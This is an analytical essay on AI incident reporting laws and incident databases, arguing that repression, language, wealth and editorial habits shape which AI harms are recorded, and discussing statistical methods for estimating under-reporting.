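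China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) summarises them as requiring providers to report "illegal content" to the government and to set up channels for users to report problems. Article 18 of the rules also gives users a right to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law. On paper, this right is close to the European one, but it covers only users.

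Article 14 also requires providers to report users who break the law with their services, so a user might reasonably hesitate to send a provider a chatbot's politically sensitive answer. The duty to report illegal content covers the state's concerns better than some of the public's. A chatbot's call to overthrow the government would clearly trigger it, but a wrong diagnosis given to a patient might not, unless officials decided that it counted as harmful false information.

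Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, require the operators of computer networks to report serious incidents to the authorities. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and most others have four. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the AI laws, but the rules don't cover harm that an AI system causes without a security failure. Agarwal and Nene find the same gap in India, where existing rules deal with cyberattacks and data breaches but miss problems such as a biased algorithm or a spam filter that blocks legitimate messages. China also reviews some AI services before release and controls how researchers disclose software flaws.

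Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the weakest of the three laws on reporting. It contains no duty to report AI incidents and no complaint procedure of its own. Owners must manage risks and act immediately when they identify serious ones, but they don't have to tell anyone. The law requires an audit only from owners who want their systems on an official list of trusted high-risk systems.

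Users in Kazakhstan have a right to an explanation of results that affect them, but the terms are partly set by the user agreement, which the system's owner would normally write. They can also ask what data a decision relied on, as far as the agreement allows. A victim can seek compensation under the Civil Code, so the law relies on people who can find out what happened, pay for a case and trust the court.

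### Which countries require incident reports

Vietnam has required reports of serious AI incidents since March 2026, and the decree setting the deadlines took effect on May 1. This contradicts the statement by Mengesha and colleagues that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

Few reports can have reached the Vietnamese authorities by then. Tilleke & Gibbins found in early June that the government had not yet launched the online portal for reports or announced a formal alternative. The law also gives systems in use before March 2026 another 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. But New York's law had not taken effect either, so a count that includes New York should include Vietnam.

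Wei and Heim counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Whether China belongs on the list depends on whether illegal content counts as an incident. If an incident must harm somebody, much of what Chinese providers have to report will not qualify. Wei and Heim were right to leave out Kazakhstan, and the Illinois law came too late to affect their count.

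Closed countries also write demanding reporting laws. Vietnam's rule covers far more systems than California's or New York's, and its deadline for urgent incidents matches New York's. The correction matters because the original statement could suggest that only open or fairly open places require such reports. It is harder to say how many true reports the laws in closed countries will produce.

### Proposals for better reporting

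The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Regulations would require organisations to report certain incidents, and individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under clear guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to file what CSET calls "citizen reports". A single government authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies and other bodies could adapt.

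Each of these routes misses something, which is the case for combining them. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out incidents and produced data analysts could not compare. A mandatory system covers only the events and organisations the law names, so it needs other reports to reveal harms that lawmakers did not expect. CSET's review found only two organisations actively collecting citizen reports of AI incidents. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate major incidents, much as transport accident boards do.

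CSET emphasises reports to an "independent external organization", and gives a government agency as one example. Where the government also runs the AI system, an agency can be external to the developer but not independent enough to reassure a complainant. The journalists and watchdog groups who would supply citizen reports may also be in prison or abroad. CSET also suggests exploring automated data collection, which depends less on people who are free to speak, though somebody still has to decide what the software records and who sees it.

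Wei and Heim take a different approach and set out the choices that anyone designing a reporting system must make. They reviewed nine industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven dimensions:

- **Policy goal:** whether the system exists for safety learning or for holding someone accountable.
- **Actors:** who submits reports and who receives them.
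- **Type of incident:** safety, rights or security.
- **Level of risk:** whether people report actual harm, near misses or earlier warning signs.
- **Enforcement:** whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
- **Anonymity:** who can learn the reporter's identity.
- **Action afterwards:** whether the recipient shares or discloses information, audits the system or takes regulatory action.

They find that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to a regulator that may fine it for them, so they suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each goal. A complainant in a closed country may face prison rather than a fine, and a promise that the system exists only for learning offers little protection if the police can read the reports.

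Confidential reporting can offer less protection where civic space is closed. The recipient knows who the reporter is but does not tell others, which protects an American pilot from an employer but not a Vietnamese user from the state if the state is the recipient. Anonymity would help more, but it makes follow-up questions harder and may not help a sole victim, whom officials can often identify from the facts of the case.

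Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because they know different things. They cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7%. A country with closed civic space could also collect these reports from pilots, air traffic staff and airports, because bird strikes don't embarrass people in power. For AI, much of the outside reporting currently comes from civil society, the source that repression removes. Civil society supplies most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

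### One article in two countries

Suppose a country with closed civic space copied Article 85 of the AI Act word for word, and a welfare office's algorithm then wrongly stopped a woman's payments. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach could complain to a market surveillance authority, which would have to take the complaint into account.

In an EU country, she might ask the welfare office for an explanation, get help from an advice group and complain to the authority. If the authority ignored her complaint, Article 85 alone would help her little. But the article applies "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies", so she could also sue the welfare office or go to an equality body. A newspaper could ask the authority what it had done with her complaint. Officials know this, which gives them a reason to take seriously even complaints that the article would let them ignore.

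In the closed country, the same wording would let her file the same complaint. The article would let a "legal person" complain on her behalf, but the government may have refused to register any group willing to do so. A lawyer might decline the case for fear of losing a licence. If the authority did nothing, she would have no independent court or newspaper to turn to, and the file would link her name to an accusation against a government office.

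The copied article would make complaining easier but would do little to reduce the risk of reprisal, which kept the wrongly matched man silent in the earlier example.

The article could still be useful if the algorithm belonged to a private lender, or if a central ministry wanted to check on the local welfare office. Even then, her chances would depend on whether somebody in the government wanted to hear about this fault, because nobody outside the government could make officials respond.

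## How AI harms reach the incident databases, and which do not

Most public knowledge of AI harm worldwide comes from three collections of incidents. Volunteers and editors build two of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The third is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which uses software to find incidents in the news. All three depend mainly on published reports. A closed country can have few entries for more ordinary reasons than repression.

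The databases also show which incidents were publicized, rather than which ones overseers know about. A ministry with its own hotline could know about hundreds of faults that no newspaper has mentioned, and a regulator may never read about an incident that AIID documents at length.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as six filters that a harm must pass in turn. The table follows 1,000 harms through them, with percentages chosen only for illustration. In the third column, 80% of the harms that reach each filter get through. In the last column, repression halves that rate at three of the filters.

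| Filter | What has to happen | Harms left at 80% per filter | Harms left if repression halves three filters |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can notice it | 800 | 800 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 640 | 640 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 512 | 256 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 410 | 102 |
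| Capture | The database picks up the report | 328 | 41 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 262 | 33 |

If four in five harms pass each of the six filters, about 26% reach the databases. If three of the filters let through only two in five, about 3% do. A country in the second situation would have an eighth as many entries as a country in the first, with the same amount of harm. If people in the second country could disclose harms as freely as people in the first, but nothing else changed, still only 66 of every 1,000 harms would reach the databases, up from 33.

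Repression most obviously affects disclosure, because a victim who fears reprisal will not talk to a reporter. It affects recording when censors delete a post or police refuse to write down a complaint. It affects capture when local newspapers cannot print the story, because the databases have nothing to find unless a foreign or exiled outlet covers it. Repression can also affect the first two filters. If a government keeps its software purchases secret, a person on a watch list may not know whether an official or an algorithm put them there. The loss of journalists and researchers also leaves fewer people to notice a pattern.

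A database defines an incident the same way for every country, but secrecy can still affect which events are counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases to compare incidents with what companies tell their investors. It excluded AIM news events about spyware or ordinary computer failures unless the summary described AI as part of how the tool worked. The rule is sensible, but a reporter covering a security agency often cannot find out whether a tool uses AI.

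Many harms go unrecorded even without repression. Mengesha and colleagues think a database is most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims with resources, as when an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral. Their example of a harm likely to go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three databases, similarly notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event that anyone could report. All its incidents came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

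Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%).

### Who and what fills the databases

Most submissions to AIID come from a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest anonymous. Most contributors submit an article they happen to have read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to find articles in other languages. Editors then decide which submissions qualify. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists another 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, the last numbered 1,618.

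Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIID in May 2024, when it had 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them. The AIAAIC had submitted another 25, so the two databases were not independent of each other. The news sites that AIID cited most often were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that the top submitters are, or have been, AIID editors, so what a few editors read strongly affects which countries appear.

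Croatia's total in the AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, rose by four in 2026 because of incidents that happened up to three years earlier. The database's roundup for February to April 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes four Croatian incidents, numbered 1456 to 1459, all involving AI-generated or manipulated videos of public figures such as the footballer Luka Modrić. One dates from 2023 and the others from August to October 2024. Similar cases from Albania and Kosovo are numbered 1451 and 1452. The closeness of the numbers suggests that someone had searched for such videos in the region. Counts can also fall for mundane reasons. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in AIID's reports in 2022 to a problem with data collection.

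AIM collects incidents automatically, without volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same happening into "events". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Another model writes a summary and names the country, using three articles from different outlets and favouring outlets that rank highly in their own countries.

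The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) has far more entries than AIID. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in mid-2026, and by early December it showed about 19,533 entries combined. But many entries are not separate harms. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to create a new entry, and news about AI harm is often late. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed it, among cases where they knew both dates.

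Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the danger, three individual cases remained. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 9,001 distinct incidents across all three databases between January 2016 and early September 2026. AIID and the AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from AIM.

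### The geography of the entries

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries averaged about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to discover than a faulty decision inside a government office. Iradukunda attributes the low shares to weak monitoring of AI harm in Africa rather than to the databases, and notes that AIID scans African newspapers and fact-checking services.

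AIID's efforts may be one reason its African share is about three times AIM's. Both databases cover the same countries under the same governments, so repression cannot easily explain the difference. How a database collects entries seems able to change a region's share threefold.

Agarwal and Nene give a breakdown by country for the AIAAIC, which had 905 incidents in May 2024. The last column of the table shows their counts divided by rounded 2024 populations.

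| Country label | Incidents | Share | Incidents per million people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.86 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.038 |
| United States and global | 26 | 2.9% | – |
| Global | 21 | 2.3% | – |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 0.014 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.44 |

China, where civic space is closed, comes third. It has two and a half times as many entries as India, which has a slightly larger population and which CIVICUS rates as repressed, one band above closed. This makes it hard to infer civic freedom directly from the counts. China uses and exports a great deal of AI, and foreign reporters follow it closely. The AIAAIC's label can also refer to a system's country of origin, so some of the 53 incidents may concern Chinese products that did harm elsewhere.

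No other closed country makes the list, so none can have had more than 18 incidents under its own name, which was Canada's total. Russia has over three times Canada's population, and Egypt nearly three times. Even China has only about a thirtieth as many incidents per person as the United States. Its 53 entries are evidence that at least some AI harms connected with a closed country reach the public record, but not that anyone inside China reported them or that a Chinese regulator acted on them.

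The kinds of harm that reach the databases may be more revealing than the number. Of 17 AIM entries dated 1 December 2026, seven were from the United States and two from Egypt, where CIVICUS has long rated civic space closed. Both Egyptian entries concerned entertainers. One was about a fake picture showing an elderly actress in poor health, and the other was about a leaked song that used a clone of a famous singer's voice. One American entry was about an Indiana state trooper arrested for using a licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. In September, an AIM entry for China consisted of a warning about AI from the country's minister of state security.

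This fits the weak form of the claim about closed civic space, that reports arrive but seldom embarrass the state. But there are only a handful of entries, and celebrity deepfakes are common everywhere. A fake photograph of two South Korean actors, for example, appeared on the same day as the Egyptian entries. AIM labels entries by country, so a researcher could test the pattern properly by sorting several years of entries by civic-space rating and by who used the system.

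The other collections would need more work. In 2024, AIID had no field for the country affected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, records neither country nor language, and warns that its counts reflect who publishes.

### Is civic space the cause?

Language could explain much of the shortfall. So could wealth, since a poor country has fewer reporters and lawyers to turn a grievance into a story. A country that uses less AI may also have fewer AI harms, in which case no reports are missing. The Croatian case shows that the count also depends heavily on where editors look. Each of these four factors can produce the same low count as repression, and closed countries often have several of them at once.

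News judgement also differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares articles about AI from online outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common kind overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them substantially less attention. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI and left-leaning ones about social and economic risks. The study covers only English-language outlets. Coverage differed even though none of the six countries has closed civic space, so a closed country's unusual mix of incidents might partly reflect ordinary differences in what editors find interesting.

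Attention to AI incidents also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. According to the proposal, the second effect is probably much larger. A country where AI is new might therefore report a larger share of its incidents than one where people are used to them.

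The African figures cannot settle whether closed civic space keeps AI harms out of the incident databases, because they combine the whole continent into a single share. CIVICUS rates Cabo Verde as open, Burundi and Sudan as closed, and other African countries in between.

A fair test would compare countries that share a language and have similar incomes but differ in civic freedom. It would run the same search for each country, including local-language sources, and divide the number of incidents by the number of AI systems in use. It should also separate reports about state-run systems from reports about privately run ones, because language, wealth and editors' habits should affect both about equally, while fear of the state should mainly suppress reports about the state.

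Suppose such a study finds 40 incidents per 1,000 private systems and 40 per 1,000 state systems in an open country, but 10 and 2 in a closed one. If ordinary obstacles explain the whole drop for private systems, they cut the count to a quarter, which would leave 10 incidents per 1,000 state systems as well. Repression could then explain the further drop from 10 to 2. This estimate of repression's effect would be too low if people were also afraid to complain about private companies, perhaps because the owners had friends in government. It could be wrong in either direction if the two governments used AI for very different purposes.

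Another option would be to follow one country as its government becomes more repressive. Its language stays the same and its wealth usually changes slowly, so a sudden fall in reports about state systems, with no matching fall for private ones, would be fairly good evidence that repression was reducing reports.

### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

City governments have a similar problem with fallen trees. A neighbourhood that reports few of them may have few, or its residents may not report the ones they see. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations, using reports to New York's 311 line and to city departments in Chicago. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, so further reports from other people show how readily residents report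 one.

The model assumes that reports about a problem arrive at random, at an average rate λ, for as long as it lasts. Researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects or works on the problem, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. In the simplest version, they then add up all the incidents and calculate

λ = number of further reports ÷ total time watched

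Suppose researchers watch ten fallen trees for 20 days each, and residents make 40 further reports about them. The reporting rate, λ, is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2 reports per tree per day, so the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five days. The chance that nobody reports a tree that lies there for T days is e^(−λT). For a tree that lies there for ten days, that chance is about 14%, but it rises to 51% in a neighbourhood with a third of the reporting rate.

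Liu and colleagues found a real gap of about that size. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees at three times the rate of residents of Queens, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of problem. Reporting rates in New York were higher where incomes were higher and more people had degrees. These residents all live in one city and can call the same line with little to fear, so a threefold gap in reporting between two countries is weak evidence of repression.

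Applying this method to AIID could give a misleading reporting rate. *From Incidents to Insights* counts 4,743 reports about 962 incidents, with between one and 58 for each, but newspapers copy each other. If forty papers reprint one agency's story, the method counts them as forty people who each noticed the harm, and the estimated reporting rate will be much too high. Censorship can have the opposite effect. If officials delete the first report and frighten the other witnesses, few duplicates follow, and the estimate will be lower than the rate at which people were willing to speak before the censorship.

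### Capture-recapture

Another method uses the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to find gaps in disease records, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies of tuberculosis in Portugal and of cases missing from a cancer registry. For two incident databases, the estimated total is

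N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents in each database and m is the number that appear in both.

Suppose one database lists 100 incidents in a country, another lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The first database contains 20 of the second's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If incidents enter the two databases independently, the first probably contains about a quarter of all incidents, so the total should be about 400. Together the databases list 160 different incidents, so about 240 are missing from both.

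Now suppose the true total is 400, but both databases draw on the same few newspapers. They still list 100 and 80 incidents, but 60 appear in both. The formula gives a total of 100 × 80 ÷ 60, or about 133. Since the two lists contain 120 different incidents, a researcher would conclude that only 13 were missing, when in fact 280 were. Shared sources increase the overlap, which makes the lists look nearly complete.

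AIID and AIM do seem to share sources. Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially, and Allmendinger and colleagues matched records across the three databases partly by looking for links to the same article. Other errors push the estimate up. If one database describes an incident from an Arabic source and the other from an English one, and a researcher doesn't recognise that the two records match, m will be too small. AIM's duplicate entries also inflate its count. These opposing errors might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

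With more than two lists, researchers can examine which ones tend to overlap and adjust for it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded. AI researchers would benefit most from a list that did not come from the news. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, which would help in countries where courts and regulators publish them.

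Neither method works where nobody reports anything. Without a first report, there is no moment from which to start counting duplicates, and with two empty lists, the capture-recapture formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a closed country, though, the more likely problem is that people report some kinds of harm and never others. Suppose newspapers can safely cover 400 harms but never cover another 600 committed by the security services. Even two independent databases would produce an estimate of around 400, which would look like the total for the whole country.

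Finding those harms requires information from sources other than reports. For example, Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figures on how often users showed signs of suicidal planning and how often its models responded badly, and combined them with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They calculated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a few of which summarised many cases.

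So nearly all of these conversations had no entry of their own, even in a country with a large and fairly free press. The entries also reflected the trend poorly, growing sixfold while the estimated harm grew by about two-thirds. The estimate is rough because it assumes other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. It was possible only because OpenAI had published its figures, and a security ministry is unlikely to publish figures on its cameras.

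## What detection is lost when journalists and watchdog groups are removed

Comparisons between countries cannot easily isolate the effects of repression, so following the same places or news outlets before and after they lose reporters is more informative. Researchers have done this for American towns whose newspapers closed and for American newspapers whose correspondents China expelled. This evidence concerns workplace accidents, pollution and the tone of news articles, and almost none of it is about AI, so it applies to AI only if AI harms come to light in similar ways.

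### Newspaper closures in the United States

The best evidence on local reporters comes from *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022), which studied facilities of publicly traded companies, such as factories, shops and warehouses. In the three years after a local daily newspaper closed, recorded violations at these facilities rose 1.1% and penalties rose 15.2%.

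The study covers 33 newspaper closures between 2003 and 2015 and 1,357 facilities in the 49 affected counties. Heese and colleagues compared the three years before the closure with the three years after at each facility, then subtracted the change over the same period at facilities in the same state whose counties had no closure. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of statewide changes, such as a recession. The full sample contains 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities from 2000 to 2017, drawn from the records of 44 federal agencies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety.

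Several checks make it less likely that local economic decline explains both the newspaper closures and the rise in violations. Before the closures, violations followed similar paths at facilities that lost a local newspaper and those that didn't. The increase came mainly from counties with little other local press, and from large companies and those that local papers often wrote about. A weak local economy should have affected obscure companies in the same county too. The spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, made closures more likely but had no obvious effect of its own on factory safety. The closures it caused also led to more violations.

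These results measure lost detection only indirectly. The study could count only violations that regulators had caught. If newspapers had merely helped regulators catch them, the count should have fallen when the papers closed. Because it rose, companies probably behaved worse once fewer people were watching them. A simple identity shows how the two effects combine:

recorded violations = actual violations × share detected

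If the share of violations detected stayed the same, actual violations rose by 1.1%. If the closures reduced that share by a tenth, actual violations must have risen by about 12% (1.011 ÷ 0.9) to produce the same recorded increase. This is why Heese and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

In a country where regulators also become weaker, recorded violations could fall while actual violations rise. If actual violations rose by 20% and the share detected halved, recorded violations would fall by 40%, which would look like a large improvement in the official figures.

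Heese and colleagues found no significant change in federal workplace safety inspections after a newspaper closure. Inspectors therefore did not make up for the missing reporters, and extra inspections are unlikely to explain the extra violations. In a smaller sample of 862 facilities, releases of toxic chemicals rose by about 18.3%. Factories must report these releases even when they are legal, so this result does not depend on regulators detecting violations.

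It is hard to say how much larger the loss would be in a country with no independent press, because each closure removed one newspaper from a country that still had national papers, working courts and more than a thousand other dailies. The effect was smaller when newspapers merged, became weeklies or moved entirely online, which suggests that the damage grows with the amount of reporting lost. Local papers are also imperfect monitors. Heese and colleagues cite research finding that the local press was reluctant to criticise DuPont, a chemical company and important advertiser, over pollution.

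For AI, the results probably apply best to harms that people in a town can see, such as errors by a hospital's triage software, because staff and patients may talk to a local reporter. They apply less well to a developer in another state. The closures seem to have had little effect on companies that the press rarely covered, so newspapers may never have done much to deter an obscure firm that sells scoring software to welfare offices.

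### China's expulsion of American correspondents

Where the domestic press cannot report freely, foreign reporters may do some of its work. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study of Russia by Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, in which critical coverage in British and American newspapers led companies to improve how they were run. On a simple version of the claim about closed civic space, a government would therefore be able to hide more by expelling foreign correspondents.

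Researchers got a chance to test this in March 2020, when China expelled journalists from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The Chinese government called the expulsions a necessary response to American treatment of Chinese media. The United States had just limited five Chinese state outlets to a total of 100 Chinese staff, in effect forcing out more than sixty people. Each of the three American papers lost more than half of its correspondents in China.

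In *Reporting after removal*, DeButts and Pan collected over 32,000 stories about China that 16 English-language outlets published between January 2019 and November 2021. They used the 13 outlets that kept their journalists to estimate what the other three would have published if their journalists had not been expelled. They identified patterns that the 13 outlets shared, measured how closely each of the three had followed those patterns before the expulsions, and used this to project its later coverage. This helps separate the effect of the expulsions from that of the pandemic, which affected every outlet's coverage at the same time.

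DeButts and Pan found no statistically significant change after the expulsions in how many stories the papers published about China, how many sources they cited, how positive their tone was or how much they relied on government announcements. If the expulsions had chilled reporting, the first two should have fallen and the last two risen. The share of stories prompted by official announcements fell by about nine percentage points, although this could be chance (p = 0.07). The share of stories with several authors or credited helpers rose by about ten points, which suggests that the papers assigned more people to each story to make up for the lost access.

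This is fairly strong evidence that news about a country need not dwindle once its government removes the reporters. The three papers lost most of their staff in China and kept producing much the same coverage, at least by these measures. But they were rich organisations covering the world's second-largest economy during a pandemic that had started there. DeButts and Pan warn that outlets might make less effort for a less prominent country, and that coverage might suffer later, as people with experience of China retire or change jobs.

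Lai (2025), in *Can autocratic power influence the media in democracies?*, reaches a different conclusion about the same expulsions. Lai compared the tone of the three papers with that of Bloomberg News, which kept a large presence in China, from six months before the expulsions to six months after. All four outlets became more negative about China, but the expelled papers did so less than Bloomberg. Lai attributes this to the papers softening their tone in the hope of being allowed back. The effect was about 7% of the earlier gap in tone between the *New York Times* and *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, or roughly four words in every thousand on Lai's scale, which subtracts negative words from positive ones.

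The studies may disagree partly because the expulsions frightened other outlets too. Lai finds that coverage softened, relative to *China Daily*, at the Associated Press, CNN, the *Los Angeles Times*, the BBC and Reuters, all of which DeButts and Pan had treated as unaffected. If those outlets also held back, the comparison would understate the effect on the expelled papers, a risk that DeButts and Pan acknowledge. The studies also cover different periods, and an average over 20 months could hide a brief softening.

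Lai's evidence is also limited, because the main comparison relies on a single outlet and Lai does not claim that it meets the conditions for proving cause and effect. But Lai checked two American papers that had no correspondents in China to lose and found no softening in either, which fits the explanation. Together, the studies suggest that the expulsions had at most a small effect on tone.

Neither study measures detection directly. A newspaper can reveal a scandal in neutral language, and it can publish as many articles as before while uncovering less. Measuring detection would require counting the stories that revealed wrongdoing not already public. DeButts and Pan mention that some expelled reporters postponed human-interest stories because they could not do them from abroad. Finding a person who was wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm may also require reporting from inside the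 country.

The expulsions are also weak evidence of what happens when a government silences its own citizens, because the foreign correspondents could keep working from another country. Two Chinese journalists, Fang Bin and Chen Qiushi, disappeared after covering the early spread of the virus in Wuhan. Foreign papers in China also depend on local assistants, who find sources and conduct interviews although the law forbids them to report. These assistants have no foreign embassy to protect them. The coverage that survived the expulsions may have depended partly on them, so a government that also silenced its own citizens could do much more damage.

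### How much autocracies overstate their record

Without independent reporters, outsiders have to rely more on official figures. Economists can check official growth figures against a reliable independent measure, but no one has a reliable independent count of AI harms.

Places generally shine more brightly at night as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light that satellites record. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares changes in this light with the growth that governments reported. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported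 as 2.7%.

Small exaggerations of annual growth add up over time. If an economy grows 2% a year for 21 years but official figures put growth at 2.7%, they will show the economy as 75% larger when it is actually about 52% larger.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017, an earlier draft) finds that differences in industry or the pace of rural electrification, which could change how light relates to income in autocracies, don't explain the gap. The gap is also wider when a government has more reason to exaggerate, as in years of low growth and before elections.

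Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as foreign trade, which the trading partner also records. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, for which no outsider has a matching record. If governments treat AI the same way, their figures on exported AI products should be more reliable than those on the error rates of their own police cameras. This is only an inference, and the 35% estimate cannot be used to work out how many AI harms a government hides.

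Democracies exaggerate their growth too. In a working paper that also uses night lights, Chan and co-authors find that overstating growth by around 1% is associated with a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government. Martinez used democracies as the baseline, so the 35% is best read as the extra exaggeration in autocracies. Martinez also used Freedom House's classification of autocracies and democracies, which is not quite the same as a division between closed and open civic space.

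A government that publishes false figures may still know the true ones. Li Keqiang, a former Chinese premier, allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. But officials who fear punishment may also mislead their superiors. In an extreme case that the Becker Friedman Institute cites, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. AI inspectors in a closed country could face the same pressure.

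### Pressure on researchers and media in the United States

Governments in more open countries can also make watchdog work harder, and the best-documented recent cases are in the United States. CIVICUS put the country on its list of places with faltering freedoms in March 2025. That December, it downgraded the country to "obstructed" and lowered its score from 62 to 56. CIVICUS Monitor's *USA downgraded in global ratings report on civic freedoms* (2025) cites the use of troops against protests in Los Angeles, arrests of journalists, threats to broadcasters' licences and President Trump's lawsuits against the media. CIVICUS openly criticizes the administration, and its secretary general compared Trump to a king, but the rating also uses outside indices.

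Funding cuts affect far more people than lawsuits do. The administration revoked federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. In his May 2025 order, Trump argued that their coverage was biased and that public funding of news was outdated. CIVICUS Monitor's *USA Watchlist 2025* (2025) adds that the administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, which had supported independent media abroad. Trump said he halted foreign aid because much of it did not serve American interests. These cuts could reduce reporting in closed countries as well as in the United States. The newspaper study makes some loss of detection plausible, but it examined newspapers that closed entirely. A station that loses part of its budget may cut entertainment before investigations.

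The clearest pressure on researchers has come through visas. Under a policy adopted in 2025, the US government can restrict entry or residence for foreigners it considers "complicit in censoring Americans" (Jacobson, 2026). In December 2025 the State Department announced sanctions against five people, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen digital rules, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The department accused them of trying to "coerce" American platforms into censoring views they opposed (The Express Tribune, 2025).

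Ahmed was especially exposed because he already lived in the United States as a lawful permanent resident. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred officials from arresting or deporting him, as JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports. He had also faced an earlier lawsuit by the social media company X, as Ha's *Trump administration seeks to deport hate speech researcher previously sued by X* (2025) notes. X had accused his group of misusing its data and driving away advertisers, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

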